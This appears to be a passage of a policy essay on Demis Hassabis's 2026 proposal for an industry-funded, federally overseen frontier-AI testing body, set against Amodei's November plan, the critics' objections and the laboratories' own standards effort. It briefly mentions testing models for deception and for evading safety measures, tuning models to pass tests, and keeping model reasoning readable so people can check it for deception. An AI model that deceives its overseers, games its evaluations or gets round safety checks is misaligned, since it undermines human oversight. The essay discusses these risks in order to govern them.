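Hassabis said he had been worried about such a race for 10 to 15 years. He would have chosen a CERN-like project instead, where the best researchers would criticize each other's ideas and understand each step before taking the next. AGI might have arrived ten years later, around 2040 on his May forecast. But people could have benefited sooner from specialized systems like AlphaFold, which the project could have produced along the way.

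This is a good answer to the objection that slower AI research means later cures. If specialized tools can deliver many of the cures, a delay to AGI harms patients much less. But any company outside the project could still have built a chatbot. Hassabis blames chatbots for the present race, because they turned AI into a product that companies could improve with engineering and money. His project would have needed the cooperation between rivals that is missing now.

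### Tools first, conscious machines later

Hassabis also wanted to go slowly on machine consciousness. When a student asked what AI should not touch, he recommended building the first AGI systems as tools, which he thought was already hard enough. Scientists and philosophers could then use those tools to develop a rigorous definition of consciousness and test machines against it. He thought society should wait until then to decide whether to cross what he called "the second Rubicon" and build machines that at least seem conscious.

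He doesn't think current systems are conscious, though he acknowledged that others disagree. His advice depends on his belief that intelligence and consciousness can be separated. If some ability that AGI needs, such as monitoring its own thoughts, also produced consciousness, developers might cross the second Rubicon by accident, and they might not notice without the definition he wants.

Developers have more control over whether a chatbot *seems* conscious, and Hassabis said the leading chatbots already reflect different views about this. But competition also affects developers' choices, since users may prefer a chatbot that appears to have feelings. The tests he proposed in July did not cover consciousness.

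### Rules that can keep up

Hassabis told Levin that ending the race to the bottom would take some form of government involvement, but he worried that regulation is slow. A rule written two years earlier would already be "ancient history", he said, and almost certainly wrong. He added that even the leading scientists wouldn't agree on a short list of checks. He wanted rules that could change quickly, probably with advice from the laboratories because they see new developments first. He said he would have more to say later in the year.

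In June, a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

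Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". It showed that the government could already stop a model very quickly, but the government had no published standard that companies could prepare for and no test to decide when a model could go back on sale. Google had its own reason to want both, because the next order might have halted Gemini.

His plan predated the order. He had mentioned his ideas to Levin in May, and Axios reported that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials. But the order gave him a real example, which was much better than a hypothetical one.

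### The July proposal

Hassabis published the plan on 14 July in the essay that repeated his line about the foothills. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that the securities industry funds and that oversees US brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. As Hassabis describes it, the new body would work like this:

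1. The United States sets up the body under federal oversight. Most of the money comes from industry, because expert staff and large-scale testing are expensive. He told Axios that independent members, such as winners of the Turing Award, should hold a majority on the board.
2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that meets the thresholds counts as a frontier model, whichever country it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Other models are exempt, including those from startups and universities.
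3. Laboratories voluntarily share their frontier models up to 30 days before release. The tests cover hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safety measures. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with anything that affects national security.
4. The body updates the tests, perhaps every three months at first. It eventually writes its own and keeps them secret, so that developers can't tune their models to pass.
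5. Once the process has proved reliable, it becomes compulsory. A frontier model then has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
6. If the situation is serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

The fifth step matters most for the prisoners' dilemma. Until then, a laboratory that refuses to take part loses only some prestige. Hassabis thought that prestige would be some incentive, because being tested would show that a company's models were among the best. It may be enough while testing delays a company by a few weeks at most, but it probably wouldn't persuade one to hold back a model it had spent billions of dollars on.

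The slowdown power is the most ambitious and least developed part of the plan. Hassabis doesn't say what evidence would trigger a slowdown, who would decide, or what would happen to a laboratory that carried on. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) compared the essay with "Plan A", a blueprint by influential researchers for delaying superintelligence through international coordination. Hassabis proposes a slowdown only if it is needed, whereas Plan A starts with a delay.

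One larger gap is that the tests are tied to release, but a laboratory can use a new model for its own research long before then. Self-improving systems, which Hassabis names as a risk, could become dangerous inside a company that has no plans to sell them.

The plan's other gap concerns models with published weights. He warned Axios that within 18 months such models might be beyond any government's control and have today's hacking abilities, along with much more serious biological and nuclear ones. The essay applies the tests to these models too, but a developer in another country could publish the weights without seeking access to the US market, and people could then copy them anywhere. The plan would do little about this unless other governments adopted it, as Hassabis hopes they will.

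### Amodei wants a law

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already proposed a government agency that could block unsafe models, based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Axios thought that he and Hassabis differed mainly over who should hold the authority. This matters because an agency with legal powers from the start wouldn't have to rely on voluntary participation.

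On 30 November Amodei published a more detailed plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main proposals: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government authority to block a model's training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

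The waiting period would address the first gap in Hassabis's plan by giving evaluators time to examine a model, even one the company never released, before it helped to produce a stronger one. Amodei also argued that only a law could make every company comply, as the prisoners' dilemma implies. However, his plan has the same difficulty abroad, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

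### Who would control the tests?

Some critics feared that the companies would control their own regulator. Three former officials and policy specialists examined the July plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* and thought a body like FINRA could work. But they compared industry funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which companies pay to rate their bonds. That arrangement damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. An independent majority on the board might not be enough, because its members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

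Their remedy is to write the standards without AI industry money but let companies pay for the shared equipment that testers use. This would keep some of the industry funding Hassabis considers necessary while making it harder for companies to influence what counts as safe.

The specialists also warned that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings would be national security secrets. They doubted that allies would accept an American body paid for by American companies as the judge of international standards. Sebastian Mallaby, who recently wrote a book on DeepMind, was less concerned about this. He said in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that regulation was urgent and that Europe would have to follow the US lead.

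Other critics expected the large laboratories to use strict rules against smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones.

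Hassabis's thresholds partly address this objection, since they would exempt a startup with an ordinary model. But a small company that built a frontier model would face the same tests as Google with far fewer staff. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about the smaller models that would be exempt, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

A third group wanted binding rules that the industry would not help run. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, with stronger safeguards at each level. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. Companies would find it much harder to choose their own tests, but the government would need to hire people who can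 test frontier models, most of whom work for the industry.

Trump called the warnings behind these plans "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the idea of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Even if Huang is right about extinction, his objection is a weak argument against the July plan, which would also test for hacking. Trump's administration had taken that danger seriously enough in June to freeze two of Anthropic's models.

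### Is the wrong regulation worse than none?

In October Hassabis said that the wrong regulation is worse than none. He also called for the right balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, as The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported that month.

The remark fits the July plan, in which tests start out voluntary, become compulsory only after they have worked, and change every few months. This reduces the chance of locking in a bad rule. The remark also fits what he told Levin about rules that are out of date within two years.

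It fits his prisoners' dilemma less well. In the table above, having no rules leaves each laboratory with 2. A clumsy rule that made both of them careful but took half a point from each in paperwork would still leave them better off, with 2.5. A rule would have to be quite bad to do more harm than the race, for example by slowing only the careful companies or by requiring outdated tests that made a dangerous model look safe. Unless he specifies which mistakes he has in mind, opponents of any bill can quote him against it.

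He also made the remark in the same month as his shorter AGI forecast, which leaves less time to get the rules right by trial and error. If the body opened in January 2027 and took a year to prove its tests, and Congress took another year to make them compulsory, the requirement would start in January 2029, three months into the period in which he now expects AGI. Hassabis wrote in July that making the tests compulsory "could quickly follow" their success, but Congress gave him little reason for optimism in the rest of 2026.

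### What existed by December?

Hassabis told Axios in July that he was hearing "very positive" feedback from the administration and that the body could be operating within months. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a proposal similar to his, which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop.

The effort then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's article for a Chinese financial news site, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

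The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's call. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a body based on Hassabis's idea.

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies planned to launch a body with that name by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, though 李 says the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. The group also had not decided whether the body would test models itself or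 leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some of this work.

| | Hassabis's plan (July) | The laboratories' own body (as planned in September) | Amodei's plan (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The companies | The federal government |
| Checks on models | Voluntary tests, compulsory later | Shared standards for outside testing | Compulsory risk assessments and audits |
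| Power to block a model | At release, once the tests are compulsory | Not set out | During training or at release |
| Limit on using a new model to build the next | None, unless the body coordinates a slowdown | Not set out | A wait of 60 to 90 days |

The laboratories' version keeps the shared standards but drops the federal oversight, and nobody has said how the standards would be enforced. It may still be useful, because common rules for reporting incidents would help companies learn from each other's mistakes, and certified auditors could start work before Congress acted. But 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. As long as one capable competitor stays out, the others still have the same reason to rush.

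On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement". The companies' warnings may have been losing their effect in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that politicians were losing patience with AI leaders and had started to see them as a serious political liability.

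Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. Amodei confirmed in November that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The prisoners' dilemma would not predict this, but six weeks is a small concession by a company whose models were improving twice as fast as before.

Hassabis had more success with a project that didn't require anyone else's approval. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute on 16 September as a forum for its own and outside researchers to study the consequences of AGI. Hassabis introduced it with Shane Legg and Google's James Manyika. The first essays on the institute's website include an evaluation of eleven policies for an economy disrupted by AI and an argument for keeping models' written reasoning readable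 so that people can check it for deception.

The DeepMind Institute responds to Hassabis's appeal at Stanford for economists and philosophers to get involved. Its subjects include giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). It can publish ideas, but it has no authority over any laboratory. Its independence will be easier to judge if it publishes a recommendation that Google doesn't want to follow.

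On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Burnham's principle is easier for governments to accept than the July plan, partly because it does not specify who would test the models or who could stop one.
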